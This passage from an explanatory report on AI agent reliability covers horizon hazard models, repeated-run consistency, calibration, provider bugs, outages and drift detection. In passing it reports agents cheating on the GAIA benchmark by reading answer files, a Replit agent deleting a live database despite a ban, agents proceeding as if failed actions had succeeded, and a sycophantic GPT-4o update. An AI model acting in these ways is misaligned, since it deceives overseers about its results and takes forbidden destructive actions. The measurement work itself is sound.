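The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task gets longer if k is below 1. Hamilton found k significantly below 1 for every AI model, typically about 0.6. For people, it was about 0.37. Newer models had lower hazard rates at every length, but k had changed little.

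The table applies these values to three hypothetical workers who all have a 50% horizon of 10 hours.

| | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Typical agent (k = 0.6) | Human value (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% horizon | 8.7 minutes | 31 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| 80% horizon | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours | 28 minutes |
| Success on a 1-hour task | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Success on a 40-hour task | 6% | 20% | 31% |

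With the 50% horizon held fixed, a falling hazard raises the success rate on very long tasks but lowers it on short ones. A lower k therefore means that more of the failures happen on tasks that look easy. The 0.4-second figure shouldn't be taken literally, because it lies far outside the range METR measured.

METR's own curve, a log-logistic, fits the data slightly better than the Weibull. Ord estimates that the log-logistic's 99% horizon is about 20 times as long as the Weibull's, which would be about 10 minutes for the typical agent in the table. He slightly favours the Weibull as more plausible in advance, but accepts that the data are not enough to choose between them. An owner who wants 99% reliability therefore cannot tell from a 10-hour horizon whether to trust the agent with 10 minutes of work or 30 seconds.

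The choice of curve also affects forecasts. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an online reanalysis, estimates that horizons double about every 4.3 months. If that rate continued, then under a constant hazard the 99% horizon would reach any given length about 2.2 years after the 50% horizon did. Under the Weibull with k = 0.6, the lag would be about 3.6 years.

### Why the hazard rate appears to fall

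METR's data record whether each run succeeded but not when a failed run went wrong, so the hazard rate comes from comparing tasks of different lengths. Differences between those tasks can make the rate fall, so a falling rate does not show that agents become more careful as they work.

Success rates vary widely even among tasks of similar length. METR examined tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to GPT-5's 50% horizon. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same tendency across 26 AI models. If every run were independent and length alone determined the chance of success, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures, but the actual share was 83%.

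Suppose an agent starts 1,000 long tasks, half of them familiar and half unfamiliar. Its chance of failing in any given hour stays at 1% on the familiar tasks and 50% on the unfamiliar ones.

| Hours completed | Familiar tasks still on course | Unfamiliar tasks still on course | Share of all remaining tasks that fail in the next hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 25.5% |
| 1 | 495 | 250 | 17.4% |
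| 2 | 490 | 125 | 11.0% |
| 9 | 457 | 1 | 1.1% |

The overall hazard rate falls from 25.5% to 1.1% because the unfamiliar tasks fail early, leaving mostly familiar ones. The agent itself is no more reliable in the tenth hour than in the first. Ord suggested in 2025 that a similar mixture, of people with different abilities, might explain the human curve.

If a mixture is the explanation, the owner may be able to lengthen the agent's horizon. An agent that always fails at 2% of tasks, however short, has no 99% horizon. The same agent may have quite a long one if the owner can recognise those tasks and exclude them from the operational envelope. METR's figures are for its own mixture of tasks, so an owner with a different mixture needs separate tests.

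Difficulty also doesn't rise steadily with task length. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for AI models and found almost no increase between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. When METR adds longer tasks, there may be other ranges of length over which difficulty barely increases.

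Researchers disagree about how much variation in difficulty among tasks of the same length affects the 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. This variation lowers the average success rate because an unusually easy task can raise an 80% chance by at most 20 percentage points, while an unusually hard one can lower it by up to 80. The online reanalysis estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 21 minutes for tasks of typical difficulty for their length, but only 0.8 minutes for tasks picked at random. METR estimated about 15 minutes.

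In the comments, a statistician who works with METR reported a similar model that gave recent systems 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. They suspected that the reanalysis had treated errors in estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. This seems a plausible explanation for much of the gap, since only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had measured human times.

### Repairing mistakes

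Agents can often notice and correct their own mistakes, which the formula pⁿ doesn't account for. A programming agent, for example, can run its code, read the error message and try again. Suppose an agent makes a mistake at 1% of the steps in a 1,000-step task. If it never repairs a mistake, it succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. If it repairs 90% of its mistakes before they do any harm, only 0.1% of steps end in a lasting error, and it succeeds about 37% of the time. If it repairs 99% of them, it succeeds about 90% of the time.

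To repair an error, an agent needs evidence that something is wrong and must respond to it. The agent in the Alex Turner case received no reply, which was evidence of a problem, but it kept waiting.

The owner can also build checks and retries into the task. At 99.9% per step, an agent completes a block of 100 steps about 90% of the time. If a dependable check follows each block and the agent can redo a failed block once from a clean start, it completes about 99% of the blocks. Its chance of finishing a task of ten blocks rises from 37% to 91%. This works only if the failures are random and the agent can undo the effects of the first attempt.

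### When one mistake leads to another

Mistakes can also make later mistakes more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of words, each with a number, and then named one word per turn. The model had to look up the number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error. That means it averaged about 95.5% accuracy per turn, and accuracy fell as the turns went on.

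Accuracy might have fallen because the conversation was getting longer or because the model was influenced by its own errors. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was somewhat lower than at the start even when every earlier answer was correct, so length played a part. It fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. They suggest that a model trained to predict likely text will tend to continue a conversation full of errors with more errors.

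Larger models handled long tasks much better but remained vulnerable to self-conditioning. Telling a model to check its answers did not fully solve the problem, while removing the earlier turns reduced it. Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering did not show the effect even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers.

Reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. When the researchers named many words at once, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

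An addition task is much simpler than most agents' work, and these models date from 2025. The result for reasoning models may not apply to mistakes in the reasoning itself. In the Mythos 5 incident, the model kept its mistaken conclusion, while copies that had not seen its earlier reasoning mostly judged the evidence correctly. The causes may differ, but in both cases a model did better when it could not see its own earlier mistakes.

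Self-conditioning affects the number of mistakes an agent makes more than its chance of a perfect run. Suppose an agent sends 1,000 payments, with a 0.1% chance of getting each one wrong, which rises to 1% after its first mistake. It still has a 37% chance of getting every payment right, because the higher rate applies only after a mistake. But it sends about 4.3 wrong payments per run on average, compared with 1 if the rate had stayed at 0.1%.

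Restarting the agent with a verified summary of the work so far, instead of its full history, can break the pattern. The summary has to include every action that has already affected the outside world, or the agent may repeat one. For example, a refund agent with no record of its earlier payments could pay the same customer twice.

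## Measuring how reliably an agent behaves

A time horizon describes average success on tasks of a given length. It does not show whether an agent that handled a refund correctly once will do so again, whether it will still succeed if the customer words the request differently, or whether it can tell when it has made a mistake.

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University address these questions with a framework of four dimensions. *Consistency* is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. *Robustness* is whether it copes with reworded instructions, altered data formats and broken tools. *Predictability* is whether its stated confidence matches its results. *Safety*, in the framework's narrow sense, is whether the agent keeps to the rules and whether any violations do little harm.

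### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

When researchers run an agent k times on the same task, they can count a success in two ways. Under *pass@k*, at least one of the k runs has to succeed. Under *pass^k*, all of them do. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

The table applies both measures to two agents that each succeed in 90% of runs. Outcome consistency, in the last row, is explained below.

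| | Always fails the same tenth of tasks | 90% chance of success at every task |
|---|---|---|
| Average success (pass@1) | 90% | 90% |
| pass@5 | 90% | 99.999% |
| pass^5 | 90% | 59% |
| pass^20 | 90% | 12% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.64 |

Pass@k suits a programmer who can test five attempts and keep one that works, but a company that receives the same kind of request every day and has to get it right each time needs pass^k.

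In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), Li, Ko and colleagues measured both on Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 business tasks such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. They ran each model 20 times on each task. Software then checked the final state of the company's simulated databases, so a run failed if the agent changed the wrong record, even if its closing message was convincing. Microsoft, where most of the team worked, gives the example of an agent that confirms a guest's special request without having entered it in the booking.

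Claude Opus 5 had the highest average success rate, 66.5%, and completed 47.5% of the tasks in all 20 runs (pass^20). Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, was 9 percentage points behind on average (57.4%) but 30 points behind on pass^20 (17.6%). The much smaller Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once on 89.4% of tasks and every time on 10.9%, so it had mixed results on nearly four tasks in five.

About 71% of Opus 5's successful runs were on tasks that it completed every time, compared with 21% for Qwen3.8-27B. If Opus 5 had had a 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would have completed almost none of them 20 times in a row.

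Success also varied with the type of business. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 69% of runs on retail tasks but only 8% on car insurance tasks, so an insurer could not have judged the model by its retail results. Real customers may be harder to serve than the simulated ones, who cooperated and never changed their goals.

### The Princeton experiment

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA consists of 165 questions that require the agent to search the web, use files and reason through several steps. In τ-bench, the agent serves simulated airline customers and has to follow the airline's rules when it changes bookings or issues refunds. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys, so the team used only the other 26.

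Each agent attempted every task five times under normal conditions. The researchers also ran the tasks with five rewordings of the instructions, with altered data formats, and with a 20% chance of a fault in each tool call. Where a model allowed it, they set the temperature to zero to reduce randomness in its choice of words. Results still varied, partly because of small numerical differences in how servers run a model.

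For the final version of the paper, the researchers also had to stop agents from cheating on the GAIA benchmark. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which lists each agent's scores, agents could open a file containing the answers, and in many cases they went straight to websites that held copies.

The task sets are small. With 26 tasks, one task changes an agent's success rate by nearly four percentage points. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks, each with a single harness, cover only a small part of agents' work, and they call the framework a starting point.

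### Consistency

*Outcome consistency* measures how far repeated runs of a task agree:

outcome consistency = (1/T) Σ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

T is the number of tasks, and p̂ₜ is the share of runs that succeed on task t. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three do.

An earlier preprint used a faulty formula that divided a slightly high estimate of the variance by the maximum possible variance. The ratio exceeded 1 whenever runs had different outcomes, and the software replaced the resulting negative score with zero. An agent that succeeded four times out of five was therefore rated as erratic as one that succeeded three times. The preprint's scores, which ranged from 30% to 75%, are out of date.

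The corrected scores on the tracker range from 0.55 to 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues still consider them low, because many agents that can solve a task often fail when they try it again. Using five runs also makes an inconsistent agent look more consistent than it is. An agent with a 50% chance of succeeding at every task would average 0.2 instead of 0, because a few runs often produce mostly successes or mostly failures by chance.

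An agent can also score high on outcome consistency by failing consistently. The least accurate agent on the tracker succeeded in 16.7% of runs and scored 0.80, while one that succeeded in 50.3% scored 0.55. The score is therefore useful only alongside the success rate.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to approach a task. This result resembles the disputed finding of Hägele and colleagues that larger models' errors can be less coherent. However, the four most accurate agents on the tracker also have the four highest scores for outcome consistency, so better agents are not necessarily less consistent.

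Three other metrics cover how an agent works. One compares how often it used each type of action in different runs, and another compares the order of those actions. Agents scored 0.77 to 0.90 on the first but only 0.58 to 0.78 on the second. The third, *resource consistency*, measures how much an agent's time, cost and number of calls vary. Scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.81, where 0.74 means a typical variation of about 30% around the average. For most models, costs were harder to predict on difficult tasks.

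Consistency isn't always desirable. A writing assistant that produced the same story every time would not be very useful, and an agent that knows several routes to a goal may get past an obstacle that stops a more rigid one. Rabanser and colleagues reply that owners can omit metrics that don't suit their purpose. For the refund agent, two customers with the same claim should get the same answer, but the order of the agent's steps may matter only to an auditor.

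### Robustness

*Fault injection* means causing faults on purpose to see how a system copes. The resulting score compares the agent's success rate with faults, A_fault, to its normal success rate, A₀:

fault robustness = min(A_fault / A₀, 1)

An agent whose success rate falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.75, the ratio of the new rate to the old. Environment robustness is the same ratio after the researchers change data field names or date formats, and prompt robustness is that ratio after they reword the instructions.

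The injected faults were mostly timeouts, server errors, rate-limit errors, and lost connections. Most agents scored close to 1, and Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents handle technical failures well.

This result may be weaker than it looks. In the published pseudocode, the software that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery, before it returns an error to the agent. Only about 10% of the faults (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would reach the agent. If the experiment followed this pseudocode, agents received errors on about 2% of calls, not 20%, and a run with ten calls would usually have no errors.

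Thinkingbox reports less favourable findings. Li and colleagues sorted failed runs by their main symptom. On average across models, 80% of failures involved an agent that did not recover from a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful search. Some agents carried on as if the action had worked. Many of these problems persist, so retrying does not help. For example, if a tool rejects a refund because a manager has not approved it, the agent has to get the approval.

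Rewording instructions caused more trouble in the Princeton tests than technical faults did. GPT-4o rewrote each task as a hurried user might type it, with abbreviations, typos and missing words. Scores for prompt robustness ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. Most of the leading models handled the rewording well on τ-bench, but several did much worse on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline agent has few possible actions, which limits the effect of a misreading, while a web researcher that misreads a question can pursue the wrong search for many steps. An owner should therefore test an agent on messages from real users as well as on tidy instructions written by staff.

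### Predictability

After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate, from 0 to 100, how confident it was that it had succeeded. They scored the answers in three ways.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of success. The researchers sort the tasks into bins by confidence and compare the two within each bin:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |ȳ_b − c̄_b|

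n_b is the number of tasks in bin b, N is the total number of tasks, ȳ_b is the share of the bin's tasks that succeeded, and c̄_b is the average confidence in the bin. If an agent reports 90% confidence in the answers in a bin and 55% of them are right, the bin has a gap of 0.35. The calibration score is 1 minus the error.

*Discrimination* is the chance that the agent was more confident in a randomly chosen success than in a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 means the agent's confidence distinguishes successes from failures no better than chance.

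The *Brier score* reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence cᵢ and the result yᵢ, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The framework subtracts it from 1 so that higher is better:

predictability = 1 − (1/T) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

The three agents in the next table each succeed at 70 tasks out of 100.

| | Always reports 70% | Always reports 95% | Reports 95% on successes and 30% on failures |
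|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Predictability | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.97 |

The first agent is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a clerk decide which refunds to check. The third is less well calibrated, but a clerk who checked every refund with a confidence below 50% would find all the mistakes.

In the Princeton tests, recent models were clearly better calibrated, especially Anthropic's, although most models were still badly overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination improved somewhat on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors. The tracker's discrimination scores range from 0.54 to 0.75.

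The predictability score also rises with accuracy, which makes progress harder to interpret. An agent that always reports its average success rate scores 0.75 if that rate is 50% and 0.84 if it is 80%. The most accurate agent on Princeton's tracker succeeded in 80% of runs and scored 0.81, less than the 0.84 it would have scored by reporting 80% every time.

A review of the preprint on PREreview, a website for open peer review, objects that a model's reports of its own confidence are unreliable and depend on how the question is worded. Rabanser and colleagues answer that most users have no practical alternative, because companies do not usually reveal the probabilities inside their leading models and a separate judge adds cost and delay. Their scores therefore describe what an ordinary customer can get from a model, which may be less than the model could provide. An owner also needs the warning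 earlier than in these tests, because a low confidence score cannot stop a payment that has already been made.

### Safety

The two safety metrics are compliance (the share of tasks with no rule violation) and harm severity (a score for how bad violations are when they occur). On τ-bench, the rules require an agent to check the customer's identity, charge and refund the right amounts, make no unauthorised changes, and resist pressure to depart from policy.

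Recent models broke the rules much less often. Compliance on the tracker, which covers both benchmarks, ranges from 0.67 to 0.99. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations on τ-bench. Severe violations were rare in these trials, but it would take far more trials to show that they are rare in general.

GPT-4o also judged the violations by reading a transcript of each run. The PREreview critique points out that the results therefore depend on a judge whose own reliability nobody had established. Rabanser and colleagues accept this limitation and plan to add human-validated measures.

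The severity scale is also inconsistent. In the judge's instructions, a score of 6 to 8 out of 10, for instance for exposing personal data, is "high", but the metric counts it as medium and gives it half the maximum weight. The compliance score is probably more dependable, because the judge only has to decide whether the agent broke a stated rule and quote the evidence.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that their metrics could have given early warning of real incidents. In one, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions that forbade it. They suggest that testing the agent with reworded instructions would have shown whether it would keep to the ban. Their argument is plausible, but they did not test the agents involved.

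### Has reliability improved?

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues found that it rose only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

This is partly due to how the score is built. Robustness makes up a third of it and already ranges from 0.84 to 0.99, so it has little room to rise. The PREreview critique also objects to equal weights, because a bank would care far more about rule violations than about varying costs. Rabanser and colleagues describe equal weighting as a default and advise owners to look at the individual metrics.

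Two agents on the tracker show why this is good advice. The first-place agent succeeded in 74.6% of runs and scored 0.75 for discrimination. The third-place agent succeeded in 80% but scored only 0.54. A company whose clerks can review doubtful cases might prefer the first-place agent, while a company that runs its agent unattended would probably do better with the third-place agent, which fails less often.

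Reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy, but it may still be improving quickly. In *New Paper*, an essay about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan note that agents would reach 100% reliability in about three years on a straight-line projection. They doubt they will, because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as the step from 90% to 99%.

A more basic objection is that sufficiently capable agents will be reliable anyway, which would make separate metrics redundant. The arithmetic partly supports this, since the lowest possible score for outcome consistency rises from 0.36 for an agent with an average success rate of 80% to 0.96 for one with 99%. Rabanser and colleagues agree that a perfect agent would be perfectly consistent, but say that current agents are far from perfect and that two agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways. In the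 essay, they estimate that unattended high-stakes work would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before it stopped mattering how an agent fails. Even that accuracy may be too low where one failure can be very costly, as with the refund agent's $100,000 mistake.

Newer and more capable models are still inconsistent, even on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a group. The highest consistency score was 92.4%, which Faisal attributes to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First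 Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, 2026).

Part of that fall is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time will answer all of four independent questions correctly only 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the failure rates are probably higher than in everyday use.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. A company whose agent reads photographed receipts should therefore test that step separately and many times, using several photographs of the same receipt.

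## Faults and changes beneath the model

An agent can start to fail even when its owner has changed nothing. The owner of the refund agent writes its instructions, but another company usually runs the model, and others may operate the payment software and the network. Any of these companies can introduce a fault or change something without telling the owner.

### Why identical requests get different answers

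The Princeton researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, yet their agents still behaved differently from run to run. At temperature zero, a model always picks the most probable next *token* (a word or part of a word), so the same request should produce the same answer. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the variation mainly to rounding and to how busy the servers are.

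Computers store most of the numbers in a model with only a few significant digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

A server processes requests from many customers together in a batch, which grows when the server is busy. With a small batch, the software may split a long sum across several processor cores to keep them all in use, whereas with a large batch each core can do a whole sum by itself. This changes the order of the additions, which changes the rounding. The difference rarely matters, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer then builds on that choice.

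Thinking Machines, an AI company, asked the model Qwen3-235B about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". Both are correct, but the same kind of variation could lead an agent to pay a refund in one run and refuse it in another.

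The remedy is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, though the engineers had done little to speed up the new method.

A server that always gives the same answer to the same request will also repeat its mistakes, so an agent's retry helps only if something in the request changes. This consistency is mostly useful for diagnosis, because an owner who sees a new answer to an old request knows that something in the system has changed.

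Damaged hardware can also cause errors. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers flipped two bits in one of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The damaged weight stays in memory and the model uses it in every later call, so one hardware fault can affect a whole task.

### Bugs in the servers

In the best-documented case of faulty servers, three bugs made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the bugs in detail.

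The first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It began on 5 August and at first affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users had a much worse experience than average.

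The second bug was a configuration mistake that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an answer, and others got code with obvious syntax errors.

The history of the third fault goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic found that its software sometimes discarded the most probable token and installed a workaround. In August 2025, engineers fixed what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a different bug. That bug was in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. With some batch sizes and model set-ups, the shortcut could pick entirely the wrong ones, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The bug was a dormant fault, as Avižienis and colleagues use the term, until the repair activated it.

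Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The bugs also produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints seemed to have no single cause.

Such a bug is hard to see in an average success rate. Suppose a request succeeds 90% of the time on the right server and 60% on the wrong one. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, overall success falls by 0.24 percentage points. A test of 500 tasks has a random error of about 2.6 points either way, which is too large to detect that fall. If 16% of requests go to the wrong server, success falls by 4.8 points, which the test could detect if it ran on the same servers and at the same time as customers' requests. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations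 continuously on its production systems.

### Changes to the product and the model

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its coding agent, Codex, in October 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found no single large cause. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, and the team removed it. Repeatedly summarising long conversations to save space made the agent less accurate. A bug in how the software restricted token choice made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

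The investigation missed a regression that an outside developer, johnzfitch, traced to a security measure that ran whenever Codex started (*Ghost in the Codex Machine*). The regression had been in the product since 1 October 2025. The developer reported it on 8 January 2026, with a way to reproduce it.

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic had a second series of problems, this time in the software around the model. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Anthropic, 2026) lists three causes. One was that the company had lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster. Another was an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer, which, combined with other prompt changes, made the agent's code worse.

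The third cause was a bug. Engineers meant the software to delete the agent's old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour, but it went on deleting reasoning at every turn after that. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier actions. The faulty code passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce inside the company, and engineers took more than a week to find it.

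A provider can also replace the model itself. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become *sycophantic*, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI later said that the results of its standard evaluations and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

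User approval is a poor safeguard against this kind of failure because people often like being agreed with. If an update made the refund agent more agreeable, it might approve more invalid claims while its customer ratings went up. The owner would need to test the new version on invalid claims from insistent customers before trusting it.

### Outages and backup models

Providers also go offline. IsDown's *AI Systems Status Report January 2026* (2026) lists 24 incidents at Anthropic that month, lasting about 89 hours in total, and 14 at OpenAI, lasting about 45 hours. Most were minor, and many customers would have noticed nothing. IsDown, which sells outage monitoring, warns against comparing providers of different sizes.

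A backup model from another company is an obvious precaution, but it can fail at the same time as the main one. On 3 September 2026, three providers had overlapping problems. Claude began returning errors shortly before 6:30 a.m. Pacific time, and Grok failed at about the same time. A routing error then kept some users out of ChatGPT and Codex from about 7:43 to 8:17, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). Info-Tech Research Group's *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* reports that Claude's main incident lasted almost three hours and Grok's more than three and a half. Users also reported trouble with Google's Gemini, but Google did not confirm it.

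The failures may have been partly connected. SpaceX, which owns Grok's developer, blamed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "compute partners". WIRED notes that Anthropic had a computing partnership with Grok's developer, but Anthropic mentioned only an infrastructure issue and named no outside source. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* (2026) found no evidence of a shared cause and noted that separate failures in the same hours disrupt customers about as much as a shared one. An owner who can't tell what two providers have in common should plan for losing both at once.

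Even when the backup is available, it will not behave like the original. Anthropic spends time before each model release adapting Claude Code to the new model, because each one behaves slightly differently even though they all come from the same company. A backup with a similar average success rate may also be much less consistent, as Kimi-K3 was compared with Claude Opus 5 in the Thinkingbox tests.

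The owner therefore has to test the backup in advance with the same tools, instructions and rules, and may have to give it a narrower job. For example, during an outage the backup might answer questions about refunds but leave the payments until later. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends deliberately causing such failures at least once a month, after deciding how much performance loss is acceptable and how quickly the system should recover.

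### Faults in the responses an agent receives

A connection can also fail partway through a task. *AgentChaos* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is a tool that tests the effects of such failures by altering the model's responses before they reach the agent's software. It can return a server error, let the request time out, empty the response, cut it to 30% of its length, garble its characters or put it in the wrong format. It can do this once, on the first three calls, on every call, or at random on 30% of calls. These options, along with some combinations of faults, make 65 configurations.

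The researchers tested four multi-agent systems, each with four different models. The table shows the average drop in success rate, in percentage points, on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

| Agent system | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Seed-1.8 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapCoder (fixed pipeline) | 49.3 | 48.6 | 46.8 | 46.5 |
| MAD (debate) | 18.3 | 24.2 | 19.1 | 17.7 |
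| AutoGen (conversation) | 21.4 | 19.4 | 20.0 | 15.4 |
| EvoMAC (repeated revision) | 23.5 | 18.5 | 20.6 | 19.9 |

MapCoder lost more than twice as much as any other system on most models, and changing the model made little difference to it. Its five agents work in a fixed sequence, which probably gives them few chances to repair a damaged response. The results support the conclusion that a rigid pipeline is much more fragile than the three alternatives, but not the paper's broader conclusion that a system's design determines its robustness, whatever the model. Tan and colleagues say that the systems ranked the same with all four models, but in their figures MAD was the second most fragile system with Claude and the least fragile with GPT-5.2.

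The losses are also larger than a company should expect in normal use. The evaluation leaves out runs in which the fault never occurred, according to the project's code repository, IntelligentDDS's *AgentChaos*. If a fault struck one task in 100, a loss of 49 points on the affected tasks would lower overall success by about half a point. The Princeton tests found agents robust to technical faults, but those tests kept all runs, and automatic retries may have hidden most of the faults. The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to.

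In AgentChaos, truncated responses caused the largest losses. When a server returns an error, the software detects the fault and tries again, but a response that stops a third of the way through can look complete, so the next agent uses it. Attempts to diagnose truncation from the agent's output were right only 4.3% of the time, and developers tended to blame the model.

*AgentCheck* (2026) found the same pattern for faults in tools. It tested five combinations of model and harness, ten times with each fault. When a tool failed to run properly, the agents passed an average of 8.6 to 10 of the 10 runs, depending on the fault. When the tool returned bad data, they passed only 4.2 to 5.2. A refund agent is thus more likely to cope with a payment system that is down than with one that returns last week's exchange rate.

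Much of the protection can come from ordinary software. Before the model sees the data, the harness can reject an incomplete response, check that an amount is in the right format and reject an exchange rate with an old date. Fault injection shows whether these checks work, but it doesn't measure how often failures occur in real use. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) bases its faults on problems that developers reported publicly. Because public reports are a biased sample, it recommends its method as a stress test and not as a way to certify an agent.

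### Detecting drift

*Drift* is a lasting change in how a system behaves or in the work it receives. Providers announce some problems, as OpenAI did on its status page in October with *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), but a system's owner cannot rely on announcements. Pan and colleagues recommend monitoring the system's inputs and outputs, including how often it declines a case and how often people overrule it. They suggest first choosing and calibrating a score, then testing it continually for change.

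One established way to do this is the *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, which factories use to detect when a machine is drifting out of adjustment. Suppose the refund agent handles 1,000 refunds a day and passes the doubtful ones to a clerk.

The owner first chooses a score, here the number of refunds passed to the clerk each day. Records from a normal period then supply a baseline, an average of 100 a day with a standard deviation of 10. The owner wants to notice a lasting rise to 110. Each day, software adds the amount by which the score exceeds 105, halfway between the two, to a running total. If the score is below 105, the total shrinks, but never below zero:

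new total = max(0, old total + today's score − 105)

An alarm sounds when the total passes a threshold. Ordinary ups and downs mostly cancel out, while a lasting rise keeps adding to the total. In this example, the true average has just risen to 110:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds passed to the clerk | 108 | 114 | 103 | 117 | 109 | 112 | 115 | 113 |
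| Running total | 3 | 12 | 10 | 22 | 26 | 33 | 43 | 51 |

No single day looks alarming, since all eight scores are within two standard deviations of the old average. With a threshold of 30, the alarm sounds on day 6. With a threshold of 50, it sounds on day 8. The higher threshold costs two days here but produces far fewer false alarms. If the daily scores are independent and follow a normal distribution, the long-run averages are:

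| Threshold | Time between false alarms | Delay in noticing a rise to 110 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 4 months | 6 days |
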